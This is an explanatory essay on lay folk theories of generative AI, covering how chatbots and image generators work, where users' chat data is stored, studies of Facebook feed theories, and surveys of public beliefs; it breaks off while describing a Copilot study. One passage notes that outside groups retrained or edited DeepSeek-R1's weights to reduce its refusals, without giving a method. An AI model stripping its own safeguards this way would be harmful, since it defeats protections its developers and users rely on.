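# Folk theories of generative AI and what they mean for lay oversight

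## What is a folk theory, and what does a generative model do with data?

Folk theories of generative AI are the informal explanations that ordinary people form of how chatbots and image generators work, and use to decide what to do with them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer typed questions, and image generators make pictures from written descriptions. Each product runs on a generative model, which produces new text, images or other content after training on many examples. Most people who use these products have never studied machine learning. Someone who believes that a chatbot copies its answers from a database has reason to trust a quotation from it, while someone who believes that every message permanently becomes part of the model has reason to leave out a symptom when asking about their health.

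These beliefs also affect how far the public can oversee AI. Lay oversight means people without special training noticing, checking, limiting, reporting or contesting what an AI system does. A patient does this when she compares the dose in a chatbot's answer with the leaflet in the medicine box, and a user does it when he finds and deletes a note the product has stored about him. But the patient checks only if she thinks the answer might be wrong, and the user looks for the note only if he knows such notes exist.

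### Folk theories and mental models

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986) calls a theory "folk" when a social group shares it and its members learn it from everyday experience or from each other, whereas specialists get their theories from scientific literature and controlled experiments. A folk theory is still a "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour.

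Kempton's example was the thermostat. Heating engineers broadly accept what he called the feedback theory, in which the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it at the chosen level. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer but no hotter. Other people hold a valve theory, in which the dial works like a tap and turning it further lets out more heat. One well-educated man, whom Kempton called Bill, compared the dial to a car's gas pedal and said that in a cold house he might turn it up high for a while and then back down. Of the 12 people in Kempton's detailed interviews, two gave the valve theory in full and at least three more gave part of it. Adding two other small studies, he estimated that 25 to 50 per cent of Americans used at least part of the theory. The estimate is rough because no national survey existed.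 The theories may also be harder to tell apart than these figures suggest. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a later British study, identified the feedback theory in people's accounts but found the other theories ambiguous.

An engineer would call the valve theory wrong because a thermostat is a switch, but Kempton explains why it works about as well as the feedback theory in daily use. Valve theorists turn the heat up when the weather gets colder. The feedback theory implies that this is pointless, but it is the right thing to do in a draughty house with unevenly heated rooms. When they come into a cold house, they set the dial above the temperature they want, and they do feel comfortable sooner because walls and furniture warm more slowly than air. They also correctly expect a lower setting to burn less fuel, although the real reason is that a cooler house loses less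 heat through its shell. One interviewee's husband used the feedback theory to conclude, wrongly, that turning the heat down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to warm everything up again in the morning. The valve theory does, however, lead to needless adjustments, and to waste when people forget to turn the dial back.

Such a theory is hard to change, partly because people may not know they have one. Bill had an explanation, predictions and habits to match, but he described himself as ignorant about thermostats. During the interview he worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old ways.

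Researchers who study how people use computers later applied the idea to social media feeds. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, added interviews with 28 users to that work and distinguished folk theories from mental models. A mental model is a person's picture of a system's parts and how they connect, while a folk theory is looser, less mechanical, and covers the system as a whole. For example, "The chatbot has a search engine, and the search engine feeds it web pages" belongs to a mental model, while "It knows everything on the internet, so it is probably right" is a folk theory. The distinction is not sharp, and one person can hold both.

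DeVito and colleagues also kept Kempton's standard, by which a folk theory is "good enough" if it helps people reach their goals, whether or not an engineer would accept it. That standard applies only partly to chatbots. People with a poor theory of heating soon feel cold and can adjust, but they may never see the result of a poor theory of data storage, because the storage happens out of sight.

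### How a chatbot works

A chatbot is a product built around a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or parts of words. The output depends on the numbers inside the function. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with the formula 2x + 5, where changing the 2 and the 5 to 4 and 7 gives a different output for the same input. A modern model has billions of such numbers, called weights.

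Training sets the weights. In the first phase, pretraining, developers start with random weights and have the network predict each next token in a very large body of text. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p was 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7, and if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. The training program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this step over the whole body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model completes it more or less at random, and later with "right", "around" or "back".

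A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers tune it further. They first train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the training program moves the model towards the kind they preferred. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), techniques applied after initial training account for a growing share of recent improvements. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) stresses that this tuning changes the weights set in pretraining rather than adding a separate layer on top of them.

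After training, the weights stay fixed while the model answers users, so a correction in one chat does not change its answers to the next customer. For each reply, the product assembles a new context, which is the text it gives the model. The context contains the provider's hidden instructions, the conversation so far and anything else the product adds. It has a maximum length, so early messages in a very long chat may drop out, and the model then answers as if the user had never written them.

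The model returns probabilities, which the product must turn into words. Suppose that after "she turned" the model gives "right" a probability of 0.6, "around" 0.3 and "back" 0.1. The product can always take the likeliest word, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the draw is by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, "right" rises to about 0.78, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to about 0.47. Another common rule, top-p sampling, keeps only the likeliest words whose probabilities together reach a cut-off, so a cut-off of 0.9 would exclude "back". The chosen word is added to the text and the cycle starts again. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. The cycle also helps explain how an answer can be fluent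 and false, since no step in it looks up facts.

Looking things up is a separate function called retrieval. The product runs a web search or queries a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the context, where it influences the answer like any other text. Lin cites a test in which retrieval improved the factual accuracy of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent without changing its weights. The model itself is therefore not a search engine, though users who think of a chatbot as one are sometimes right about the product.

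Two more stores of data are outside the model. A memory feature keeps notes about a user and adds them to the context of later conversations, so a chatbot can bring up a child's allergy weeks after the parent mentioned it. The chat log is the provider's record of the conversation. The provider keeps it whether or not the memory feature is on, and may later use it to train another model.

### How an image generator works

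Image generators also train first and generate later, but most use a method called diffusion. Developers collect a very large number of pictures with captions. The training program mixes random noise into a picture, anything from a faint speckle to complete static, and the network estimates what noise was added, given the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level. In symbols, the noisy picture is a·x + b·e, where x is the original, e is the noise, and a and b set the proportions. The program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between e and the network's estimate of it across the whole collection. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise, uses the network and the user's description to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats this, often for a few dozen steps, until a picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture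 for the same words. The generator has no library of pictures to cut pieces from at this stage, although its weights can occasionally reproduce a training picture almost unchanged. Some newer systems do not use diffusion and produce a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text.

### Six misconceptions and the truth in them

Lin's article sets common beliefs about language models against a technical account much like the one above. He builds it on four distinctions:

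- Pretraining is one thing and the deployed system another. The product that people use includes tuning, hidden instructions, filters, search and other tools.
- The learned distribution differs from any particular sample. The model holds probabilities for a huge range of continuations, and a user sees one draw under one group of settings.
- Information can sit in the weights, in the context, or in external stores such as logs and memory notes.
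- Competence at a task differs from agency, meaning beliefs, wishes and intentions of one's own.

Each of the six misconceptions blurs at least one of these, and in each Lin finds something true.

| Misconception | The true part | What it blurs |
|---|---|---|
| "It is just autocomplete", or a "stochastic parrot" | Pretraining does teach models to predict the next token | Pretraining and the deployed system |
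| "It is the average of the internet" | Pretraining does fit the patterns of a huge body of text | The distribution and a single sample |
| "It just memorises its training data" | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | Weights, context and external stores |
| "It remembers everything about me", or "it remembers nothing" | Products may keep separate stores; the weights stay fixed and the context is limited | Weights, context and external stores |
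| "Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core" | Separate filters do exist, and providers can sometimes remove them without retraining | Training and deployment |
| "It thinks like a human", or "it understands nothing" | Models perform many tasks well without a human-like body or mind | Competence and agency |

Lin argues against the autocomplete slogan by showing what a predictor can do with tools. GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. It was still predicting tokens, but some of those tokens were database queries, and the results were added to its context. The "average of the internet" slogan has some support. Lin attributes bland answers to product choices such as cautious instructions and low temperature, but he also cites research in which readers found stories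 written with a model's help more creative individually, though the stories were more alike as a group.

Companies' explanations of memorisation can mislead in the opposite direction. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of their training data and likens ChatGPT to a teacher who has studied widely and explains without reciting. The weights do not contain a folder of documents, but Lin notes that models can reproduce snippets of their training text, especially boilerplate and famous passages. A reader of OpenAI's explanation would hardly expect this. Whether a model "stores" a text it can recite is partly a matter of definition, which makes little difference to a person whose text is reproduced.

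The belief in a removable filter is partly right about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with publicly available weights. A filter on the company's servers interrupts or overwrites the official app's answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Other refusals come from the model's weights, and outside groups have had to retrain or edit the model to reduce them. They report that these changes largely preserved its other abilities.

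Lin's claims in the last row of the table are less well supported. He states that current models have no human-like understanding and no consciousness, but he writes in his conclusion that his framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand. The second position is safer because his distinction between competence and agency cannot show whether models understand or are conscious, although it does show that a fluent apology is poor evidence of remorse and that a missing body is poor evidence of incapacity.

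Lin uses "folk" to describe a kind of explanation, not the education of the person giving it, so the same researcher may use a technical account at work and a slogan at dinner. Several of the slogans began as careful arguments by specialists and became folk theories when people repeated them without their original limits. Lin points to research showing that computer science papers increasingly describe AI in human terms, and he finds the same confusions in academic publishers' rules for authors. The publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, for instance, state that these systems cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking, as though that were a single ability that a system has or lacks.

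Lin chose these policies as illustrations, so they cannot show how common such wording is. One of his criticisms also seems too harsh. The American Psychological Association warns authors that the organisation running a generative AI system will probably have access to what they enter. Lin objects that this lumps together products with very different storage rules, but the warning is sound advice for an author with an ordinary personal account.

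### Where one message goes

Suppose a user with a personal ChatGPT account types, "Dr Okafor says I have Crohn's disease. What can I eat?" The message first goes into the model's context, together with OpenAI's instructions and any notes from earlier chats. The model then computes an answer without changing its weights. When the user asks a second question, ChatGPT sends the first message again with it, so the model can still take the diagnosis into account. A new chat doesn't include the diagnosis unless it is supplied from somewhere else, such as notes from earlier chats.

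The chat log is one such store. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat stays in the account until the user deletes it. It then disappears from view at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent removal within 30 days. OpenAI can still keep a copy that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, as well as anything it must keep for security or legal reasons. In 2025, for example, a court order in the New York Times's lawsuit required OpenAI for some months to keep chats it would otherwise have erased. If the user had also uploaded the doctor's letter, they would have to delete the saved file separately.

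The memory feature may also have stored a note that the user has Crohn's disease. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories are stored separately from chats, so the note can outlast the conversation it came from. To remove the diagnosis, the user has to delete the note, the conversation and anything else that contains it, and OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up, though it sounds like deletion.

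People may also read the message. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to see users' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters, or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, chats that human reviewers have seen are kept for up to three years even if the user deletes them. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but that step alone doesn't remove names written in the chat, such as a doctor's.

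The last place the message might end up is a later model. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT undergoes "further training on the conversations people have with it" unless the user opts out, and opting out covers new conversations only. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, so the doctor's name might never reach a model. If it did, deleting the chat afterwards would not remove it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that a deleted chat with its own chatbot, Claude, will not go into future training but remains in training runs already under way and in models that have finished training. A trained model has no entry for this patient that anyone could look up and erase. The message, along with a vast quantity of other text, has shifted a very large number of weights by tiny amounts. The model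 would probably never reproduce a single mention of one person's illness, but the user cannot remove its effect on the weights either.

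## What have studies of social media feeds shown about folk theories?

Much of what researchers know about folk theories of software comes from studying an older hidden process, the social media feed, which is the stream of posts that a site such as Facebook shows each user. Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006. By the mid-2010s, its algorithm weighed close to 100,000 factors to choose among posts from a user's friends, and nothing on the screen showed that other posts were missing.

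### Missing posts and missing friends

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They chose people to resemble the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and income, though about half worked or studied at the local university. All but one used Facebook every day. The interviewers asked participants whether a story would appear in their feeds if a friend made it visible to all her friends. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5 per cent) believed that it would, and did not know that Facebook left anything out.

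These 25 people explained what they didn't see in other ways. When they missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too seldom. When a friend never appeared, they attributed it to the friend. Seven assumed that such friends didn't post. One participant thought a friend with family troubles had closed her account, and others concluded that friends had dropped them over politics or had never felt close to them. Not knowing about the algorithm therefore left people with false beliefs about their friends as well as incomplete knowledge of Facebook.

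The other 15 participants knew about the filter, and most of them had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more posts from some friends than from others. One had about 900 friends and seemed to see posts from only 30 of them. A few had visited friends' pages and found posts that had never appeared in their feeds. Seven reasoned that Facebook must filter posts because there were too many to show. Only three had learned about the filter from other people or the news.

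Participants' years on Facebook and number of friends made no noticeable difference to whether they knew about the filter, but how actively they used the site did. Everyone who opened Facebook more than 20 times a day knew about the filter, as did all seven people who managed a Facebook page or group. The six participants who had never adjusted their feed settings were all unaware of it. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people learn little from mere exposure to a system and have to engage actively with it to discover its hidden parts. The evidence from settings is weak, because people who already know about a filter have more reason to adjust it. The page managers are better evidence, because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached, and they could infer from this that their personal posts were filtered too.

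### What FeedVis showed

The researchers then showed each participant what Facebook had left out of their feed. Their tool, FeedVis, collected up to a week of posts from all of a participant's friends and displayed them in two columns. The right column showed the posts that had appeared in the feed. The left column showed every post, with the hidden ones on a white background and the others on blue. Another screen grouped friends by the share of their posts that had appeared in the feed, from "rarely shown" (at most 10%) to "mostly shown" (at least 90%). Participants could also move friends and posts to the categories they preferred.

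The length of the left-hand column astonished 15 of the people who had not known about the filter. One compared the experience to waking up in *The Matrix*. Nineteen participants, including some who already knew about the filter, expressed dissatisfaction or anger, especially when they found that it had hidden posts from close friends or relatives. One saw a hidden post from a friend who needed support and said she would have responded to it.

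Many participants' anger faded as they read on. Much of the hidden material was birthday greetings and comments between other people, and 21 participants came to appreciate the filtering. Participants disagreed with Facebook much more about friends than about individual posts. When they rearranged the results, they moved 43 per cent of their friends to a different category on average, but only 17 per cent of a random sample of 20 posts.

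Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered an email about what had changed. Twenty-one said they had begun trying to influence what their feeds showed. Some sorted posts by date, some became more careful about what they "liked", and some visited a friend's page to make that friend's posts reappear. One person felt less snubbed when her own posts got no response, because she now knew that many friends had never seen them. Another stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. Satisfaction with the feed fell for six people and stayed the same or rose for the other 24.

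Eslami and colleagues write that knowing about the algorithm increased satisfaction over time. Their figures don't quite support this, because the 24 people they count include some whose satisfaction stayed the same. The study also had no control group, relied on self-reported behavior, and lost a quarter of its participants before the follow-up. It does show that most people in this small group accepted a filter once they could see what it removed.

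### Ten theories of the feed

While participants looked through FeedVis, the researchers asked them to describe any patterns aloud. In a second paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) sorted these explanations into ten folk theories. The news site Quartz published the list with participants' own words in *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”*.

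| Theory | What users believed |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with a friend, the more of that friend's posts you see |
| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Plain text travels further than photos or videos |
| Narcissus | You see more of people who resemble you, such as members of the same rugby club |
| Original content | Your own photo travels further than one you share from another page |
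| Control panel | Your settings, and the posts you have hidden, determine what appears |
| Loud and quiet friends | How often friends post matters, since one of them could otherwise bury the rest |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is powerful and perceptive, and nobody can fully know how it works |
| Fresh blood | New friends appear more often |
| Randomness | Facebook shows an arbitrary share of each friend's posts |

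Some of these theories were partly right. Facebook's help pages at the time attributed its choices to users' connections and their activity on the site, which supports the personal engagement theory, and users could hide posts and unfollow friends, as the control panel theory assumes. The format theory was harder to judge because it came from a user's observation of which posts did well, and the user could not know what else had affected the posts' reach. Users could also combine theories. One participant usually hid a post after "liking" it, so as not to hear about the subject all the time, which fits both the personal engagement and the control panel theories.

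The researchers then asked how participants would change their feeds, for example to make a cousin's story appear. Participants relied on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and control panel. Eight of the 40 could think of no way to do it. One frustrated woman said, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!" The other theories explained the feed but didn't suggest a useful way to change it. Someone who believes that Facebook picks posts at random has nothing to adjust, whereas even Kempton's valve theorists could adjust a thermostat.

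FeedVis was also an early test of what designers call seams, which are visible hints in an interface that show users part of an otherwise hidden automatic process. Software companies usually aim for "seamless" products, whose workings nobody has to think about. With FeedVis, users quickly formed theories about the feed and based their plans on them. They could also check their guesses. For example, someone who thought Facebook favoured photos could look at whether the hidden posts were mostly text. But FeedVis showed which posts Facebook had hidden and not the rule it had applied, so users could reject a bad theory more easily than confirm a good one, and the forty people who used it arrived at ten theories.

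*Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (Eslamimehdiabadi, 2019), a doctoral dissertation that extended this work to the review site Yelp, reports that users of opaque systems try to add seams themselves by looking for ways to make the algorithm's effects visible. It also reports that users who saw more about how an algorithm filtered reviews understood its decisions better but did not change their minds about whether they agreed with them.

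### Where a theory comes from

FeedVis showed people the evidence directly, while DeVito and colleagues studied how people form theories without such help. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, most of them students, about the site each posted to most often (Facebook, Instagram or Twitter). The interviewer wrote down every factor that a participant thought might affect who saw their posts. The participant then arranged these factors on index cards to show how the site determined this. Most made a ranked list or a simple flowchart, and the interviewer went through it card by card, asking how they knew about each factor. Finally, the participant could revise the arrangement with extra cards naming factors from earlier research, such as location, time of posting and celebrity status.

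Eighty-nine per cent of participants drew on clues from the platform itself to form their theories. An exchange student from Singapore decided that location didn't matter on Instagram, because friends in the United States appeared no more often than friends at home. Another participant saw a button for rejecting similar content and inferred that Facebook must sort posts by content. Half of the participants combined such clues with outside information, mainly from friends, partners and the media.

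Skill seemed to affect which sources people preferred. Those who relied only on the platform all scored above the group's average on a test of web skills, while those who relied only on outside sources all scored below it. One person in the second group had tagged friends freely on Facebook without realising that friends of those friends would see the posts, until a friend phoned to complain and explained the privacy settings. The study had only 28 participants, so the pattern needs further research, but it suggests that less skilled users may learn how a system works only after something has gone wrong.

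All the participants combined several pieces of information, and many added guesses about the platforms' motives. One reasoned that Instagram must favour celebrities because they bring in money, and built other factors around that idea. Others checked one source against another. A participant who had long suspected that likes and comments affected the Facebook feed became sure of it when her boyfriend told her so. He had read it on Reddit, a discussion site, where the person who posted it may have been guessing too.

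The final test of a folk theory was whether it was useful. A student from India wanted friends at home to see photos of life in America, but the photos got little attention. After noticing that Instagram's search results seemed to depend on hashtags, the student came to believe that hashtags mainly determined who saw a post, and began to use them. The photos then reached more people, including the intended friends, so the student had no reason to find out whether hashtags really mattered that much.

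DeVito and colleagues judged 61 per cent of the theories to be malleable, meaning that participants readily revised them, and 29 per cent to be rigid, and could not classify the rest. One participant used three times as many factors in the second arrangement as in the first. People with rigid theories tended to rely on their own observations and build long chains of inference from them. The malleable share may be too high, because the interviewers introduced the extra cards as factors that people often mention, and some participants may have included them out of politeness or because they seemed authoritative.

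### Theories on a changing platform

A folk theory that works can stop working when the company changes its algorithm. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) gave 25 LGBTQ+ users regular tasks over seven weeks and then interviewed them. Many had strong reasons to care who saw their posts. DeVito gives the hypothetical example of a woman who fills her posts with tags so that Facebook will show them to the local queer community and not to her intolerant family. The tags work for a month, until Facebook changes something.

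DeVito sorted participants' thinking into four levels of complexity. At the level of basic awareness, people know that an algorithm does something but not what. One participant drew it as "internet magic". At the next level, which she calls causal powers, they can name an effect, such as choosing which posts friends see. People with mechanistic fragments can list factors they think the algorithm weighs. People at the level of mechanistic ordering, which comes close to a mental model, can also explain how the factors work together, often in the form "if many people like it, then it goes to the top".

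Every participant noticed changes to visible features, such as a new button. All but three also noticed changes in what the algorithm did, though they often described these changes without mentioning an algorithm, and some mistook them for changes to features. Their response depended less on technical understanding than on what DeVito calls platform spirit, a user's sense of what a site is and what it is for. People tended to put in the work of adapting if the change fitted their idea of the site, and to use the site less or leave if it didn't.

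All 25 participants knew that algorithms were involved, whereas most of Eslami's had not. The two groups differed too much for the comparison to show a trend. DeVito also argues that studies looking for a definite understanding of an algorithm miss vaguer awareness, and so make users seem more ignorant than they are.

### What larger surveys add

Surveys cover more people than interviews do, but in less detail. In 2015 Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray asked Facebook users whether they thought their feeds showed every post their friends created, and analysed the written answers. They found a wide range of beliefs about the feed and guesses about what caused its behaviour. These beliefs also affect the algorithm, because users act on them and the algorithm responds to what users do.

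By 2018 the filtering was widely known, but many users still felt they did not understand it. According to Fortune (2018), 53 per cent of American adults who used Facebook told the Pew Research Center that they did not understand well why certain posts appeared in their feeds, and only 14 per cent said they understood it very well. Twenty-eight per cent thought ordinary users had no control over what they saw. Younger adults felt better informed than older ones. These answers measure confidence, so a person with a firm but mistaken theory would have counted as well informed.

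Other surveys collected the ideas themselves. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, asked more than 3,000 people for metaphors for the Facebook feed and Twitter. They grouped the metaphors into folk theories using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that tend to go together, and repeated the analysis on a new sample. Metaphors can capture the beliefs of people who could not express them by arranging index cards. Ytre-Arne and Moe (2020), in *Folk theories of algorithms*, analysed free-text answers from a nationally representative Norwegian survey from 2019 and identified five theories, in which algorithms are confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative. These are closer to judgements of what algorithms do to people than to explanations of how a feed works. Earlier writers had described "digital resignation", but Ytre-Arne and Moe found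 mainly irritation, which they think has a small but significant potential to lead to political action.

### When actions seem to have no effect

Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, found more frustration among 21 people who took part in design workshops in 2024. All had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, some self-diagnosed, and most used Instagram, YouTube or TikTok daily. They believed companies deliberately filled feeds with whatever kept people watching. They also believed feeds revealed private information, since anyone looking over their shoulder could see the videos on mental health and guess what they had watched before.

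Milton and colleagues use "entanglement" for the difficulty these users had in connecting what they did, how the feed changed and how it made them feel. Sometimes users could not find the control they needed, such as a way to reset a feed that had drifted from gardening videos to anti-vaccine content. Sometimes several controls looked plausible and they had to guess which to use. They also thought platforms treated watching a video in horror the same as watching it with enjoyment. Almost all said the controls for rejecting content did not work, and one participant had blocked an account about seven times and still saw its videos.

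The workshops could not establish whether the controls failed, because users could not tell a weak or delayed effect from no effect. Either way, people in this position cannot easily use experience to improve their theories. The student with the hashtags saw a result soon after changing tactics, but Milton's participants often saw nothing they could interpret, and distrust of the company seemed a reasonable conclusion. The participants' conditions may have made them more alert than other users to the emotional effects of a feed, so the study does not show how common the problem is.

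### What carries over to generative AI

Much of this should apply to chatbots and image generators. People who can't see a process still explain its results, often with causes they already know. They will probably combine their own experience with advice from friends and guesses about the company's motives, and keep a theory as long as it seems useful.

In 2015, a Facebook user who suspected that the feed was filtered could visit a friend's page and find a post the feed had left out. Chatbot users cannot make this comparison, because a chatbot composes its answer instead of selecting from existing posts, and the other answers it might have given exist only as probabilities. Users can ask again and get a different reply, but they cannot tell whether the difference came from randomness in generating the answer, a stored note about them or a new web search. They can check a dose in the answer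 against the leaflet in the medicine box, but this does not test their theory of how the chatbot works. A wrong dose is consistent both with the belief that the chatbot copied a bad website and with the fact that a language model predicts text.

Current feeds are closer to chatbots in this respect than Facebook was in 2015. Instagram and TikTok recommend posts from all over the platform, so their users, like chatbot users, don't know what has been left out. Chatbot users can test their theories more easily than feed users, because they can reword a question and see the result in seconds. But these tests are unreliable because answers vary randomly, and a user may credit a polite phrase for an answer that was better by luck. The closest chatbot equivalent of a hidden post is text that the product adds to the context, such as the provider's instructions, notes from a memory feature and search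 results. An interface could show users some of this text, as FeedVis showed hidden posts.

Chatbots also offer explanations of themselves. The woman who wanted to see her cousin's story could not ask the Facebook feed why it was missing, but a chatbot user can ask why the chatbot gave an answer or what happens to the conversation, and gets a fluent reply. The model generates that reply from its weights and context, as it does any other. The reply may be accurate if the training data or the provider's instructions described the product correctly, or if the product retrieves a help page, but otherwise it is a plausible guess.

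Such a reply comes from the platform but sounds like advice from a knowledgeable friend, which blurs DeVito and colleagues' distinction between inside and outside sources. People with weaker web skills may be especially likely to accept it, since they relied most on explanations from others in that study. When a user asks a chatbot to confirm a hunch, the hunch also becomes part of the prompt and can influence the reply.

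## How do people think a chatbot produces its answers?

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,301 American adults, weighted to match the national population. In the survey, 86 per cent correctly answered that chatbots write text and answer questions, but far fewer knew how chatbots produce their answers. The institute's report focused on attitudes to AI, but it also released the full data. Mishra (2026) used these data in *How do people think AI works?* to calculate how many people chose each of the four explanations the survey offered of how chatbots produce answers.

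| What the AI does when someone asks a question | Share | What is true in it |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Many products search the web or a set of documents before answering |
| Guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% | This describes the language model itself |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Some products replace an answer with a fixed refusal |
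| Passes the question to a human, who writes the answer | 6% | People wrote and ranked example answers during training |

The three mistaken explanations all fit something that users can see. For decades, people who typed a question into a box got back something that already existed, such as a web page or a train time, and a chatbot answers just as fast and is often right. Many older customer-service bots did run on scripts, and the cautious style that Lin calls the "assistant voice" can make modern chatbots sound scripted too. Even the belief that a human is in the background is understandable, since the words often appear one after another in the first person, as if somebody were typing.

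The shares add up to 100 per cent with no "don't know" answers, so some respondents were probably guessing. People who had never thought about the question may have picked the database because it sounded most like a computer. Using chatbots didn't seem to help, since 27 per cent of regular users chose word prediction and 44 per cent chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. Eslami and colleagues found something similar on Facebook, where using the site for years didn't teach people about its filter.

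The pollsters also asked how AI systems learn to write. Thirty-nine per cent chose the best answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. A third thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23 per cent thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Providers do write instructions for their chatbots, and developers do tune models on answers that people wrote, so many who chose these two options had mistaken a small part of the process for the whole.

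A newer poll suggests that wider use has not closed the gap. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of American adults had used at least one major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50 per cent in November 2024. The share who said they understood the basics of how AI works rose from 50 to 59 per cent. But when the 5,154 respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, their average score was 48 per cent, about what they would get by guessing. Daily users averaged 49 per cent, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics.

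Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, concludes that using AI seems to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. But people who are comfortable with technology may also be quicker to start using AI, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers recruited participants through an online panel, not by random sampling, and the survey's statements were about AI in general.

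In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, 8 per cent named robots or science fiction, and only 3 per cent named search engines. Many people nonetheless explain a chatbot's answers as though it were a search engine.

### Magic, search and prediction

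Polls offer people ready-made explanations, but interviews require them to supply their own. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 ChatGPT users in 2023 about their past chats and had them draw how the system turns a question into an answer. Like DeVito's index cards, drawing makes people commit to parts and connections, so the result is closer to a mental model than a spoken answer usually is.

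Zhang and colleagues sorted the explanations into three models. Some participants treated ChatGPT as magic, with no real account of how it turns a message into an answer. Others saw it as a "super searcher" that looks through stored information for material matching the question. Only people with technical backgrounds described a system that predicts its answer word by word.

The magic model sounds the least informed, but it involves the fewest errors. Like the participant who drew Facebook's algorithm as "internet magic", these users know that something happens and don't pretend to know what. Users who see the chatbot as a super-searcher have a more detailed picture and can draw wrong conclusions from it, for example that every quotation in an answer must exist somewhere.

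People often combine explanations. Four people interviewed for *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) described ChatGPT as a tool that mines or scrapes large stores of internet data, but they also mentioned prediction. Someone with this mixed view would have had to leave out half of it to answer the Searchlight question. The 45 per cent who chose the database may therefore include people who know that the chatbot composes its sentences but think it takes the facts from a database.

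How people explain a nonsensical answer depends partly on their experience. According to *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro found that people with a computer-science background or long experience of language models treated such an answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, which unsettled them. The theory that a chatbot looks up its answers can't easily explain nonsense, because a database with missing or wrong entries still doesn't produce rambling text. A user who knows no other mechanism may well conclude that the chatbot has a will.

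### Where the explanations come from

For *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) held focus groups with laypeople about chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants had theories about how a chatbot works, where its knowledge comes from, what it is like, and what they could expect from it. They formed these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", by trying chatbots out, and by comparing them with familiar things. The theories shaped how they used chatbots.

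People also draw their theories of chatbots from technical terms, whereas few social media users had a name for what the feed was doing. These terms can mislead when people read them literally. "Machine learning" can suggest that a chatbot learns from every conversation as it happens, although a model's weights stay fixed while it answers. Specialists use "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact, but only 51 per cent of respondents in the Searchlight poll knew what it meant. Twenty-one per cent thought the AI was creating images in its mind, and 18 per cent thought that too many questions had overwhelmed it.

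*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how people learn from trying out a chatbot. The researchers recruited 20 students at King's College London who had used other chatbots or voice assistants but not Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. The students used Copilot in the sidebar of the Edge web browser to look up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and to plan a weekend trip with a museum and a restaurant, thinking aloud as they worked. The interviewer then asked why Copilot had included this information and these links, and what else it might have returned.

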